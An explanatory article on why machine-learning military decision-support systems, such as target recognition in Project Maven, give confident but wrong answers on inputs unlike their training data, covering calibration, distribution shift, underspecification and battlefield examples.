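# Military decision-support systems that fail outside their training data without warning

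## What does it mean for a military system to work outside its training data?

A military *decision-support system* is software that gives analyses, predictions or recommendations to a person, who then decides. Armed forces use such systems to find vehicles in drone footage, combine intelligence reports, propose targets and draft plans. Many newer systems use machine learning, which means they derive their rules from a large collection of examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. These systems work best on inputs that resemble the examples. When an input is different, they usually still return an answer, often with a high confidence score, and nothing on the operator's screen marks that answer as a guess.

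In 2021, Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. The news site Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then data from another sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right about 25% of the time on the new data, while its confidence was about 90%. He called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data that the Air Force had supplied, not the algorithm.

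This is an official's spoken account of one old test. It doesn't include the number of images, a description of the software or an explanation of where the 90% came from. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the account doesn't show which change caused the drop in accuracy. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) stretches the account a little by placing the 25% "in real conditions", whereas Simpson described a test with a second sensor. The test is a very simple example of accuracy collapsing while confidence stays high, but its figures don't indicate how well current systems perform.

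### Learning from examples

A program like the one Simpson described is a *classifier*, which sorts each input into one of a fixed list of classes. To build one, engineers collect images and people label them, say as "missile", "truck" or "empty ground". The software takes an image, computes a score for every class and compares the scores with the label. It then adjusts its internal numbers, possibly many millions of them, so that the correct class would score slightly higher next time. After enough repetitions, the highest-scoring class usually matches the label.

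The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its observations on the report *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, explains that a learned system may identify a missile by how closely it matches the objects labelled "missile" in its training data. No one gives the system a description of what a missile looks like, so whatever reliably accompanied the label can count towards the match, including the angle of the shadows or the texture that one particular sensor gives to metal. If the training data contained only oblique views, the outline, shadow and background in an overhead view are all new to the system, even though a person would see the same object from another side.

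A system's *training distribution* is the range of inputs its training examples came from, including how often each kind of input occurs. In the Air Force case, it apparently covered only one missile, one sensor and one kind of angle. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the training distribution and the inputs the system receives in use. An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input is one that comes from outside the training distribution.

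Engineers normally check a classifier on *held-out data*, which are labelled examples that they set aside before training. This guards against a system that has merely memorised its training images. The score on such a test is the average loss over *n* examples,

$$R_{emp}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f(x_i), y_i)$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the classifier's answer for input $x_i$, $y_i$ is the correct label, and the loss $L$ can be as simple as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. What a commander would like to have is the expected loss on the inputs still to come. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey of the field, set out the condition that links the two: the average approaches the expected loss as *n* grows, provided that the examples and the future inputs come from the same distribution.

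Suppose a classifier gets 950 of 1,000 held-out images right. Its accuracy on further images of the same kind is then likely between roughly 93.5% and 96.5%. Testing it on more images of the same kind would narrow that range, but would not measure its accuracy on images of another kind.

How often each kind of input appears matters too. For example, a system that is right on 95% of oblique images and 25% of overhead ones would score 88% on a test set with nine oblique images for every overhead one. If the unit that receives it flies mostly overhead missions and the proportions reverse, accuracy would fall to 32%, even though the test included both kinds of image. A headline accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what was in the test set.

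### Confidence and calibration

A classifier usually returns a *confidence score* with each label, a number between 0 and 1 that looks like the probability that the label is right. The score can be read that way only if the system is *calibrated*, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy. A calibrated system is right on 90% of the answers it gives at 90% confidence. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the example of software that reads eye scans for signs of disease. If it is calibrated, 80% of the scans it scores at 80% come from diseased eyes. A doctor can act on such scores, and would probably order more tests for a patient at 30% than for one at 0.1%, even though neither scan counts as "likely diseased".

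An intelligence analyst could use a calibrated score in the same way, checking the doubtful detections first. With Simpson's figures, if the program reported 20 missiles, each with a score of 90%, the analyst would reasonably expect about two false detections. At 25% accuracy, there would be about fifteen.

A program can be well calibrated and still inaccurate. One that was right a quarter of the time and reported 25% confidence would be perfectly calibrated but too inaccurate for choosing targets. Simpson said that the low accuracy was not the most worrying part of the exercise. People ignore a poor detector or send it back when its scores reflect its accuracy, but they may use it if it reports high confidence.

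Engineers measure calibration on held-out data, as they do accuracy, so the result has the same limit. Rudner and Toner write that a model that seems well calibrated is not guaranteed to stay so on data meaningfully different from its training data. This is partly because a classifier's scores must add up to one across the available classes, even when none of them fits.

### New views, new objects and new answers

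Inputs can depart from the training data in several ways, and the right response differs from one to another.

Under *covariate shift*, the objects are the same but look different. In the notation of Tamang and colleagues, the distribution of inputs $P(X)$ changes, while $P(Y|X)$, the chance of each label given the input, stays the same. Their example is a classifier trained on pictures of dogs on grass that is then given a picture of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. Tanks under snow would be a military equivalent. The Air Force test was mostly a case of covariate shift, since both sensors viewed surface-to-surface missiles. The correct label is among those the classifier can choose, and users want the system to find it despite the change in appearance.

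*Semantic shift* occurs when a system is given an object from a class that its training labels did not include. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a classifier for dogs and cats that receives a fox. A battlefield version might be a combine harvester shown to software whose only labels are "tank", "artillery" and "truck". Better recognition of tanks and trucks would not help, because every available label is wrong. The useful response is *abstention*, in which the system gives no answer or passes the case to a person.

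Sometimes an object looks the same as before but the correct answer has changed. An army captures a tank, and the same vehicle now belongs to the other side. A building changes use, as in Minab in Iran, where a school occupied a building that had once stood inside a military compound. Here $P(Y|X)$ changes while $P(X)$ may stay the same. Tamang and colleagues class these cases as semantic shift, together with the new classes, because in both the relation between input and label no longer holds. For military purposes it is better to keep them separate. A harvester differs visibly from a tank, so software that compares new images with old ones has something to detect, but a converted building may have the same roof, walls and yard as in the training image. In that case, studying the image will not reveal the change, and the correction has to come from newer information, such as a later photograph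 of the street, a report from someone who has been there, or a register of schools.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

An OOD input does not always cause an error. Simpson's program was still right about a quarter of the time on the second sensor's data, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. Rudner and Toner describe a self-driving car that was trained on data from San Francisco and then has to drive in a Boston winter, where snow makes failure more likely but not certain. A classifier whose training images showed only green fields may still easily recognise a tank on red soil. An input is *in-task* if the system still does its job well enough on it, whether or not the input comes from the training distribution.

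Errors are also common on familiar inputs. A classifier with 95% accuracy on held-out data gets one image in twenty wrong, even though all of those images are of the kind it learned from. Some images do not contain enough information to identify an object. According to Pentagon figures first published in 2024 and cited by Livingstone, Maven, the US military's main system of this type, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The poor-visibility images may have been out-of-distribution, but fog can also hide a truck from a system trained on thousands of foggy images. The figures do not show which explanation is correct.

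More varied training data may help with the unfamiliar view, while a hidden truck calls for a better sensor or a second look. Even when an alarm for unfamiliar inputs works as designed, it will flag some correct answers and miss some wrong ones.

### What the systems do in armed forces today

Decision-support software is much older than machine learning. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace it to the 1970s, when such systems relied on elaborate decision trees. The ICRC contrasts such rule-based systems, which always give the same output for the same input, with learned ones, which work on probabilities. The possible uses it lists include advising on whom or what to attack, whom to detain and for how long, and what strategy to adopt.

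Detecting objects in imagery is the use closest to Simpson's test. Most large systems also combine many sources into one picture, which is called *fusion*. Palantir's Maven Smart System brings satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals into a single interface. It also classifies targets and recommends weapons.

Other software nominates targets. Wood and colleagues describe two Israeli systems that do this, both known mostly from press reports. Gospel proposes buildings and other structures, and Lavender gives individuals a risk score based on phone and messaging patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of residence. Such data has a training distribution just as pictures do. Frequent moves might help identify a fighter in quiet times but be true of half the population once a war has displaced it, so the right answer would change even though the input had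 not.

Planning tools draft *courses of action*, the military term for alternative plans. Breaking Defense (2025) reported a US exercise in which human staff and AI tools planned strikes on a given set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. The staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, and the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, or 400 times as many plans per minute. These rates don't measure the quality of the plans, and a person needs far longer than eight seconds to check ten of them.

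Armed forces also use *language models*, which learn from very large amounts of text and generate replies to questions asked in ordinary language. *Phase two of military AI has arrived* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) covered the US military's use of chatbot-style tools for intelligence analysis during deployments. Livingstone reported in March 2026 that Maven used Claude, a language model from Anthropic, to rank targets by importance and draft legal justifications for strikes. It is much harder to say what lies outside the training data of models like this, because the training text covers nearly every subject.

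*AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) observes that available products blur the lines between these tasks. One product may contain an image classifier, an anomaly detector and a language model, each with its own training distribution. If the classifier mislabels a harvester as a tank, the language model receives the word "tank" in an ordinary sentence that resembles its training data. The commander may then receive a fluent summary that repeats the mistake.

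A senior Pentagon official said the Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Another official credited the system with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

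None of this makes Maven an *autonomous weapon*, which Wood and colleagues define as a system that can select and engage targets without human input at the time. But the gap can be narrow in practice. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) explain in *Beyond Targeting* that once a person approves, Maven automatically passes target information and fire orders to artillery units, so software acts both before and after the approval. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* argues that policymakers have neglected these tools because they wrongly presume that human judgment stays intact when software only shapes the use of force. It objects that the software's recommendations set the range of options before a person gets involved, and that they are hard to verify under time pressure.

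The distinction between autonomous weapons and decision support still matters when a system fails outside its training data. An autonomous weapon that misclassifies a vehicle can act on the error at once. With decision support, a person has the chance to prevent that, but they need some reason to doubt the system's answer, and a confidence score of 90% doesn't give them one.

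## Why does a learned system answer confidently when the input is unfamiliar?

The 90% on an operator's screen comes from a short calculation at the very end of the classifier. Most current image classifiers are *neural networks*, which pass an input through many layers of simple arithmetic. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers called *features*, each of which measures some pattern in the picture, such as an edge or a texture. The last layer multiplies every feature by a weight and adds up the results, once for each class. The total for a class is its *logit*. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, write it as

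$$z_c(x) = w_c^{\top} G(x) + b_c$$

where $G(x)$ is the list of features for input $x$, $w_c$ holds the weights for class $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant.

Logits can be of any size, positive or negative. A function called *softmax* turns them into shares between 0 and 1:

$$P(y=c \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_c(x)}}{\sum_{c'=1}^{k} e^{z_{c'}(x)}}$$

The system divides a total of 1 into $k$ shares, one for each class in the training labels, with no share for "none of these". The class with the largest share becomes the answer, and its share becomes the confidence score.

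In the combine harvester example, the software's only labels are "tank", "artillery" and "truck". If their logits are 2, −1 and −3 respectively, softmax gives "tank" a confidence score of about 95%. Logits of −6, −9 and −11 would give the same score, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Even if very low logits meant that no class fitted well, the confidence score would not show it.

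Softmax can produce low confidence. Three equal logits would give each class 33%, and an operator would probably notice. The harvester has to get one of the three labels because there is no "none" class, but high confidence also requires one logit to be much larger than the others, and moving away from the training data can create that gap.

### An example with two classes

Suppose a system sorts objects into classes A and B using a single measurement $x$. The logit for A is $x$, the logit for B is $-x$, and all the training examples lie between −1 and 1. The share for A is

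$$P(A \mid x) = \frac{e^{x}}{e^{x}+e^{-x}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2x}}$$

At $x = 0$, where the classes meet, the system's confidence is 0.5. It is 0.88 at $x = 1$, the edge of the training data, 0.9975 at $x = 3$, and above 0.99999999 at $x = 10$. The training data contains nothing near $x = 10$, but the system's confidence there is much higher than on any training example.

Training has taught this system only which side of zero belongs to which class. The formula treats distance from zero as evidence for the class, which works well enough between −1 and 1. An input of 10 might be an extreme member of class A, but it might also be a third kind of object or a reading from a broken sensor.

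### The ReLU theorem

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large family of neural networks behaves like this small example. These networks are built from *ReLU* units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, so the graph of each unit is two straight lines joined at a kink. A network of these units is *piecewise linear*, meaning that the space of possible inputs divides into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and inside each region the logits follow a formula of the form $f(x) = Vx + a$. Several common layer types, including convolution and pooling, preserve this property.

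Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a larger and larger number $\alpha$. The scaled inputs lie on a straight line running outwards. This line can cross only finitely many regions, and it can't return to one it has left, so eventually it stays in a single region. From there on, every logit changes at a constant rate. The class whose logit rises fastest, here called $k$, pulls ahead, its lead grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and softmax turns that lead into a confidence approaching 1:

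$$P(y=k \mid \alpha x) \to 1 \quad \text{as} \quad \alpha \to \infty$$

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical rows in $V$ in any region, so no two logits respond to the input in exactly the same way. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition, since ordinary training would hardly ever produce identical rows. The result holds for "almost any" input, not every input, because two classes can tie for the fastest-rising logit in a few exceptional directions. Refusing answers below a confidence threshold does not solve the problem, because confidence on these inputs eventually exceeds any threshold below 1.

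The theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum and an image can't be scaled up forever. It applies more closely to data with no natural upper limit, such as counts of phone calls. To test how much the limit on pixel values matters, Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until their networks reached 99.9% confidence, then forced the pixel values back into the valid range. On each of four datasets, ordinary networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of these images.

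Drones will not photograph scaled-up noise, so the tests on other pictures are more informative. One network learned to recognise ten classes of animals and vehicles from small photographs. The table shows its average confidence on different kinds of image, with ordinary training and with Hein and colleagues' proposed remedy.

| Images | Ordinary training | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs of the ten known classes | 0.95 | 0.95 |
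| House numbers | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| Photographs from a dataset of other objects | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Random noise | 0.83 | 0.10 |

The remedy adds noise images to the training data. For each image, training searches for the slight variation that gets the highest confidence, then adjusts the network to lower that confidence. This reduced confidence on noise to 0.10, the minimum possible with ten classes, without increasing errors on the original task. But it did not change confidence on photographs of other objects, the table's closest match to a harvester in a field.

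Even with ordinary training, confidence was lower on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably (2023)* presents this as part of a general pattern in which predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs move away from the training data. The constant is roughly the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. With ten equally common classes, that would be about 10% for each. But if 80% of the training vehicles were trucks, it would be about 80% "truck", which still looks confident. This hypothesis describes what often happens on real datasets, while the theorem describes inputs scaled without limit, so both can be right. The lower averages are somewhat reassuring for an operator, but a confidence of 0.80 for a house number is still far too high.

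The theorem does not fully cover newer designs. Rashid and colleagues point out that *layer normalisation*, which rescales the values inside a network separately for each input, keeps the logits within bounds. Transformers, the design behind language models and many recent image models, use it. But the bounds can still be wide, and with two classes, a difference of 10 between the logits is enough to give 99.995% confidence.

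Rashid and colleagues also propose giving the network an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. The logit for this class uses the squares of the features, so it outgrows all the other logits far from the training data. They prove that this keeps confidence in the original classes from approaching 1 in that region. They have no such proof for unfamiliar inputs closer to the training data, where the method relies on a second set of training images that someone has to choose in advance.

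### Features the training never needed

Training changes a network only in ways that help it separate the labeled classes. A network that separates tanks from trucks can use a feature that detects long tubes, because tanks have guns. Many combine harvesters have a long pipe for unloading grain. They also have a wide cutting head at the front, unlike any tank or truck, but detecting cutting heads would not have helped the network separate its training images. The pipe could therefore raise the logit for "tank" while the cutting head does nothing to lower it.

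One explanation, from *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025), is that training gives small weights to features that don't help separate the known classes, and so discards information that could have marked an object as unknown. Their method recovers some of this information and recognised unknown objects better than earlier methods. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) describes a harder case, in which the network's features barely capture the new pattern, so there is little to recover.

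An unknown object can have almost the same features as a known one. *Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) identifies this overlap as a cause of unjustifiably high confidence. The last layer works only with the features, so a harvester with the same features as a tank gets the same score.

### Models that pass the same test

Training data also doesn't always determine which features a network will use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data. Which one it produces depends on details such as the *random seed*, a number that fixes the random choices in training, including the network's starting weights.

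Underspecification differs from cases where the wrong feature clearly predicts the label in the training data. One skin cancer classifier relied heavily on the ink that surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. Ink predicted the label in those images, so any network trained on them would tend to use it. With underspecification, two networks can learn from the same images and then fail in different ways.

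In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), for example, networks learned to classify strings of brackets from training examples that fitted two different rules. One rule accepts a string if its brackets are properly nested, the other if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The string ")(" passes only the second. On a test made up entirely of such strings, networks that had learned the nesting rule scored 100%, and those that had learned to count scored 0%.

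D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. The networks' accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the distorted images. On average, two of these networks disagreed on about 16% of the ordinary photographs and 51% of photographs that showed objects in unusual settings.

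In another experiment, which resembles the Air Force's change of sensor, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect eye disease in retinal photographs, again changing only the seed. For two of the models, confidence matched accuracy almost equally well on the four camera types in the training data, but their calibration clearly differed on a fifth type. The size of the difference is uncertain because the fifth type supplied only 287 images, but no test on the first four could have revealed it.

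Researchers still treat variation between random seeds in training as an open problem. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority (2025)* argues that comparisons between medical imaging models need stronger evidence because results vary so much with the seed. Training several versions and keeping the best one is not a dependable solution. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds (2026)* examined how often one can prove that small changes to an input will not alter a network's answer. The seeds that did best on one test set also did best on a second for handwritten digits, but the two results were only weakly related for images of frost on Mars. An army that trained ten versions of a target classifier and fielded the top scorer could have the same problem, and each retraining could change how the system behaves on unfamiliar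 inputs even if its test score stayed the same.

### How calibration changes under shift

Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the *expected calibration error* (ECE). They sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

$$ECE = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{|S_b|}{N}\,\bigl|acc(S_b) - conf(S_b)\bigr|$$

Here $S_b$ is the set of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. An ECE of 0 means that confidence matches accuracy in every bin. The Air Force program's figures would give an ECE of about 0.65 if all its confidence scores were close to 90%.

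A common correction is *temperature scaling*, which divides all the logits by one constant. Engineers choose the constant that makes confidence best match accuracy on held-out data. The scaling changes the system's confidence but not its answers.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the classic test of whether such corrections still work under distribution shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They distorted test images in 80 ways, using 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortions became stronger, whichever method they used. For networks trained on small photographs, the median ECE across the distortions was 0.127 without correction, 0.049 with temperature scaling and 0.037 for an *ensemble*, which averages the answers of several separately trained networks. In the worst quarter of cases, the ECE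 was at least 0.288 without correction, 0.180 with temperature scaling and 0.110 for the ensemble. They concluded that good calibration on familiar data does not usually carry over to shifted data.

Those networks are now old, and some newer ones do better. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that recent image models tend to be underconfident on familiar photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time but had an ECE of 0.094, mostly because its confidence scores were too low. On a newly collected set of similar photographs, the ECE of the recent models fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of older models rose. Shift generally raises confidence relative to accuracy, which here offset part of the recent models' underconfidence.

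This makes recalibration risky. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE on familiar photographs from 0.094 to 0.016. But for EVA, another recent model, Hekler and colleagues found that the same correction increased the ECE by 0.034 under the strongest distortions, because it removed the underconfidence that had served as a safety margin.

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on real changes, such as new hospital scanners and new locations. Models that started from a large pre-trained network were better calibrated than those trained from scratch. For single models, adding some unrelated pictures of textures to the recalibration data also helped under shift. They found that improving calibration under shift often made it worse on familiar data, so a developer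 may have to choose which conditions matter more.

The closest evidence to military use comes from satellite and aerial images, and it is much less encouraging. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 networks, half of them pre-trained on such images. They kept each network fixed and trained only a final layer for the task, then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images. On clear images, average accuracy was 84% and the expected calibration error (ECE) was below 0.04. Accuracy fell to 34% at the middle of five levels of cloud and 15% at the highest, where the ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 by network. Almost all the networks were overconfident.

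At that highest level, cloud covers the whole image, so low accuracy is partly unavoidable. The failure is that confidence doesn't fall with accuracy. Temperature scaling didn't usefully change this. At the middle level of cloud, the average ECE of the networks pre-trained on satellite and aerial images was 0.400 before the correction and 0.403 after. A different type of final layer roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images. Discarding the least confident 10% of answers raises accuracy on clear images but barely helped under the heaviest cloud.

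Networks pre-trained on satellite and aerial images were more overconfident than those pre-trained on everyday photographs when the test images differed from the training data. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that this is because the first group's features change less when an image deteriorates. If cloud hardly alters the features, it also hardly alters the confidence that the last layer computes from them. The evidence is a correlation, and one network with similarly stable features was the least overconfident of all. The clouds were also simulated, and fully retraining the networks might have given better results.

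The results of these studies depend on the model, the kind of image and the kind of shift, so they don't justify a general claim that modern systems are overconfident or that the problem has gone away. For a buyer, good calibration on clear images is also weak evidence of good calibration in other conditions. When Lehmann and colleagues ranked their networks by calibration on clear images and again under moderate cloud, the two rankings were almost unrelated.

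### Why the user can't see the problem

An operator who distrusts a score can't tell from the output what it is based on. The last layer reduces hundreds or thousands of features to one logit per class, and many different combinations of features can produce the same score. A score of 90% for "tank" could come from a turret and a gun, or from a harvester's pipe and muddy ground like that in most of the training images of tanks. The operator should treat these two cases very differently but sees the same 90% in both.

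A specialist can follow the branches of a short decision tree to find the rule that produced an answer. A neural network's developers can read every weight, but there may be many millions of them, and none is labeled with what it measures. A shortcut like the surgeons' ink can therefore go unnoticed as long as it keeps giving the right answers.

D'Amour and colleagues could tell their two retinal models apart because they had images from the fifth camera labeled with the correct diagnosis. A military unit that starts receiving images from a new sensor usually has no correct labels to compare with the system's answers, and may not get any until after it has acted on those answers.

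## Why does war push systems beyond their training data?

A good score on held-out images predicts good results in the field only if the images there are of the same kinds. Armed forces often can't ensure this, because they may have little data from the place where the next war starts and their opponents want the system to fail.

### New places, weather and sensors

Project Maven, the US programme that produced the Maven Smart System, is the best-documented case. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book about it in 2026, told The Wire China that its early data came from places where US drones were already flying, such as Iraq, Afghanistan and Somalia. When the US military used the algorithms in the Philippines, accuracy fell to 30% or lower. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book, puts accuracy in Afghanistan at 70%. The background had changed from dusty ground to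 green jungle, and the objects were different too, so covariate shift and semantic shift probably occurred together.

The war in Ukraine brought further changes in 2022. Manson said the algorithms couldn't recognise objects in snow or pick out tanks that had lost their turrets, and detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. Recognising a tank with a missing turret matters for *battle damage assessment*, the judgement of whether a strike has worked. If software labels a wreck as a working tank, staff may overcount the enemy's forces or fire a second missile at it.

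Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven scored about 60%, against 84% for people. York (2024), in *NYT*, an article for the Kyiv Independent, adds that the task was to identify a tank and that Maven's score fell to 30% in snow. York gives no figure for soldiers in snow, so it is unclear how much their scores would also have fallen. According to Manson, Maven's scores began to recover after companies retrained the algorithms on images from Ukraine. Retraining can't help an algorithm find a tank that snow has completely hidden, so at least part of the drop probably came from differences between the new images and the training data. But the military also brought in more satellites, and better images may explain some of the recovery.

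These figures describe an earlier version, and no comparable public figure seems to exist for the current one. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from 2026, describes a dramatic improvement in performance since exercises in 2023 and 2024. It gives no accuracy figure, and from those exercises it cites only the size of a targeting team, which had about 20 people compared with over 2,000 in an earlier one.

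The early accuracy figures for Project Maven are hard to compare. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an accuracy of about 80% a week into the first combat trials in 2017, but *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) says more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. Both figures could be true if they measure different things. Suppose drone footage contains 100 vehicles, and the software finds 80 of them but also marks 100 rocks as vehicles. It has found 80% of the vehicles, but 100 of its 180 detections, or 56%, are wrong.

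A new sensor or viewing angle can push a system beyond its training data as much as a new country can. Synthetic aperture radar builds images from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, explain that a small change in angle can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect most strongly. Two radar images of the same tank may therefore have bright spots in different places. Manson said that at sea, a drop of spray on the lens can disrupt tracking on a vessel with only one camera.

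### Few images of an opponent's equipment

Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that opponents try to hide their most valuable weapons, which are often rare. An army may have thousands of pictures of its own tanks but only a handful of an enemy's new missile launcher.

Targeting also requires finer labels than general analysis does. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) gives the example of Russian tanks: an analyst may only need to know that a vehicle is a tank, but the choice of target can depend on whether it is a T-72 or a T-90. Each type needs its own labelled images, and these become outdated as the opponent modifies its vehicles. Pierson, a former director for analysis at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, adds that secrecy rules routinely keep developers from seeing the images they need for retraining.

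Labelling is a separate problem. Maven's first labellers were volunteers from the armed services, and Manson said their work was inconsistent. Some got so frustrated that they wrote expletives on the images. *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (Deng, 2023) cites a survey in which only 13% of active-duty US personnel said their agency had the systems to label data effectively.

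One response is to train systems on *synthetic data*, or artificial examples. Engineers can build a computer model of a launcher and generate thousands of already labeled pictures of it from different angles and in different weather. Deng writes that synthetic data can provide examples where no real data exist, but that it is no "silver bullet".

Synthetic images contain only what the engineers thought to include. If every launcher in them is clean and evenly lit, a network may learn to rely on sharp edges that mud and netting hide on a real launcher. Zhou and colleagues report that the gap between simulated and measured radar images often limits how directly engineers can use the simulated ones. Testing on more synthetic images would not reveal the problem, because they would have the same flaws as the training data.

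### Opponents who adapt

In *Four Battlegrounds*, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and Pentagon official, describes an early example from the Squad X programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. According to Business Insider, the DARPA team spent six days with a group of Marines training a system to detect people. Eight Marines then put it in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to touch it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and giggled as they approached, and one walked holding branches from a fir tree. According to Inquirer Technology's *DARPA Robot Fooled By Marines Hiding In Boxes*, the system detected none of them.

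The training data presumably showed people moving in ordinary ways. A human guard would have been suspicious of a giggling box. This was a game with an experimental system, so it isn't evidence of how often current detectors fail, but it illustrates why a test score is less informative against an opponent. Suppose a detector finds 95% of people who approach it normally. That figure is an average over the ways people happen to move. Once one person discovers that a box works, everyone can use one, and the detection rate could fall close to zero with no change in the software.

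Camouflage makes real targets look unfamiliar, but decoys are designed to match what the software has already seen. An inflatable tank may closely resemble the tanks in the training images, and the better the decoy, the less likely the software is to treat it as unusual. As with the converted building in Minab, correcting the mistake requires other information, such as a heat sensor reading or a report from the ground.

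Some tricks that would never fool a person work on software. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes an experiment in which researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and an object-recognition algorithm classified the apple as an iPod.

### Tools used for the wrong task

Users can also take a system outside its training distribution by using it for a new task. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that measures public sentiment in one dialect of Arabic and may mislead staff who use it to assess social movements across the Middle East.

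Tools without a defined scope are a particular concern. Early demonstrations of military products based on language models showed something like an all-purpose "battle buddy" that could identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, propose courses of action and send commands to an uncrewed vehicle. Developers can thoroughly test a tool that does one thing, such as working out which ground a sniper can see from a given point. Users of an all-purpose assistant may not know which tasks its developers tested, and the conversational interface encourages them to try others.

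Changing a tool's purpose is difficult even when developers do it deliberately. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson describes an attempt to adapt Maven's algorithms, which had looked for objects such as tanks in satellite images, to recognise Chinese ships from drones. The developers had a huge amount of new data, and the algorithms sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer, but she said automatic target recognition on these drones had not succeeded. She partly blamed late deliveries and the difficulty of fitting the software to many kinds of drone, so the data were not the only problem.

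### Physical events and human choices

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about what people will do. A ballistic missile's point of impact depends on things like its speed, direction and air resistance. Engineers can measure these, fire test missiles and compare the results with the predictions. Weather also follows physical laws, and there is a huge amount of data on it, but Probasco and colleagues note that forecasts are reliable for only about a week.

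Predicting an uprising is much harder. Uprisings depend on opinions that nobody can observe directly, and there are at most a few hundred historical examples. Patterns from one population may not hold in another. Simulation doesn't solve this, because its designers don't know how the causes produce an uprising.

Some uncertainty would remain even with perfect records, as it does about an opponent's next move in rock, paper, scissors. Probasco and colleagues therefore suggest changing how software presents its output. It could report that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators, instead of giving a 90% chance of an uprising. A commander would then know what the number is based on, but someone would still have to judge whether the new case resembles the old ones.

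Such predictions can still be useful if people use them cautiously. *Raven Sentry* describes a tool of the same name that used news reports, social media posts and imagery to predict which areas were at risk of insurgent attack. Analysts then looked more closely at those areas. A false alarm wasted some of their time, although a missed attack could do far more harm.

Nuclear war is the extreme case because, as Scharre pointed out in a debate covered by Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, no training data exist for it. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in combat since 1945, when propeller-driven planes dropped them. Scharre worried that an early-warning system might predict accurately throughout peacetime, leading people to trust it, and then fail in its first real crisis.

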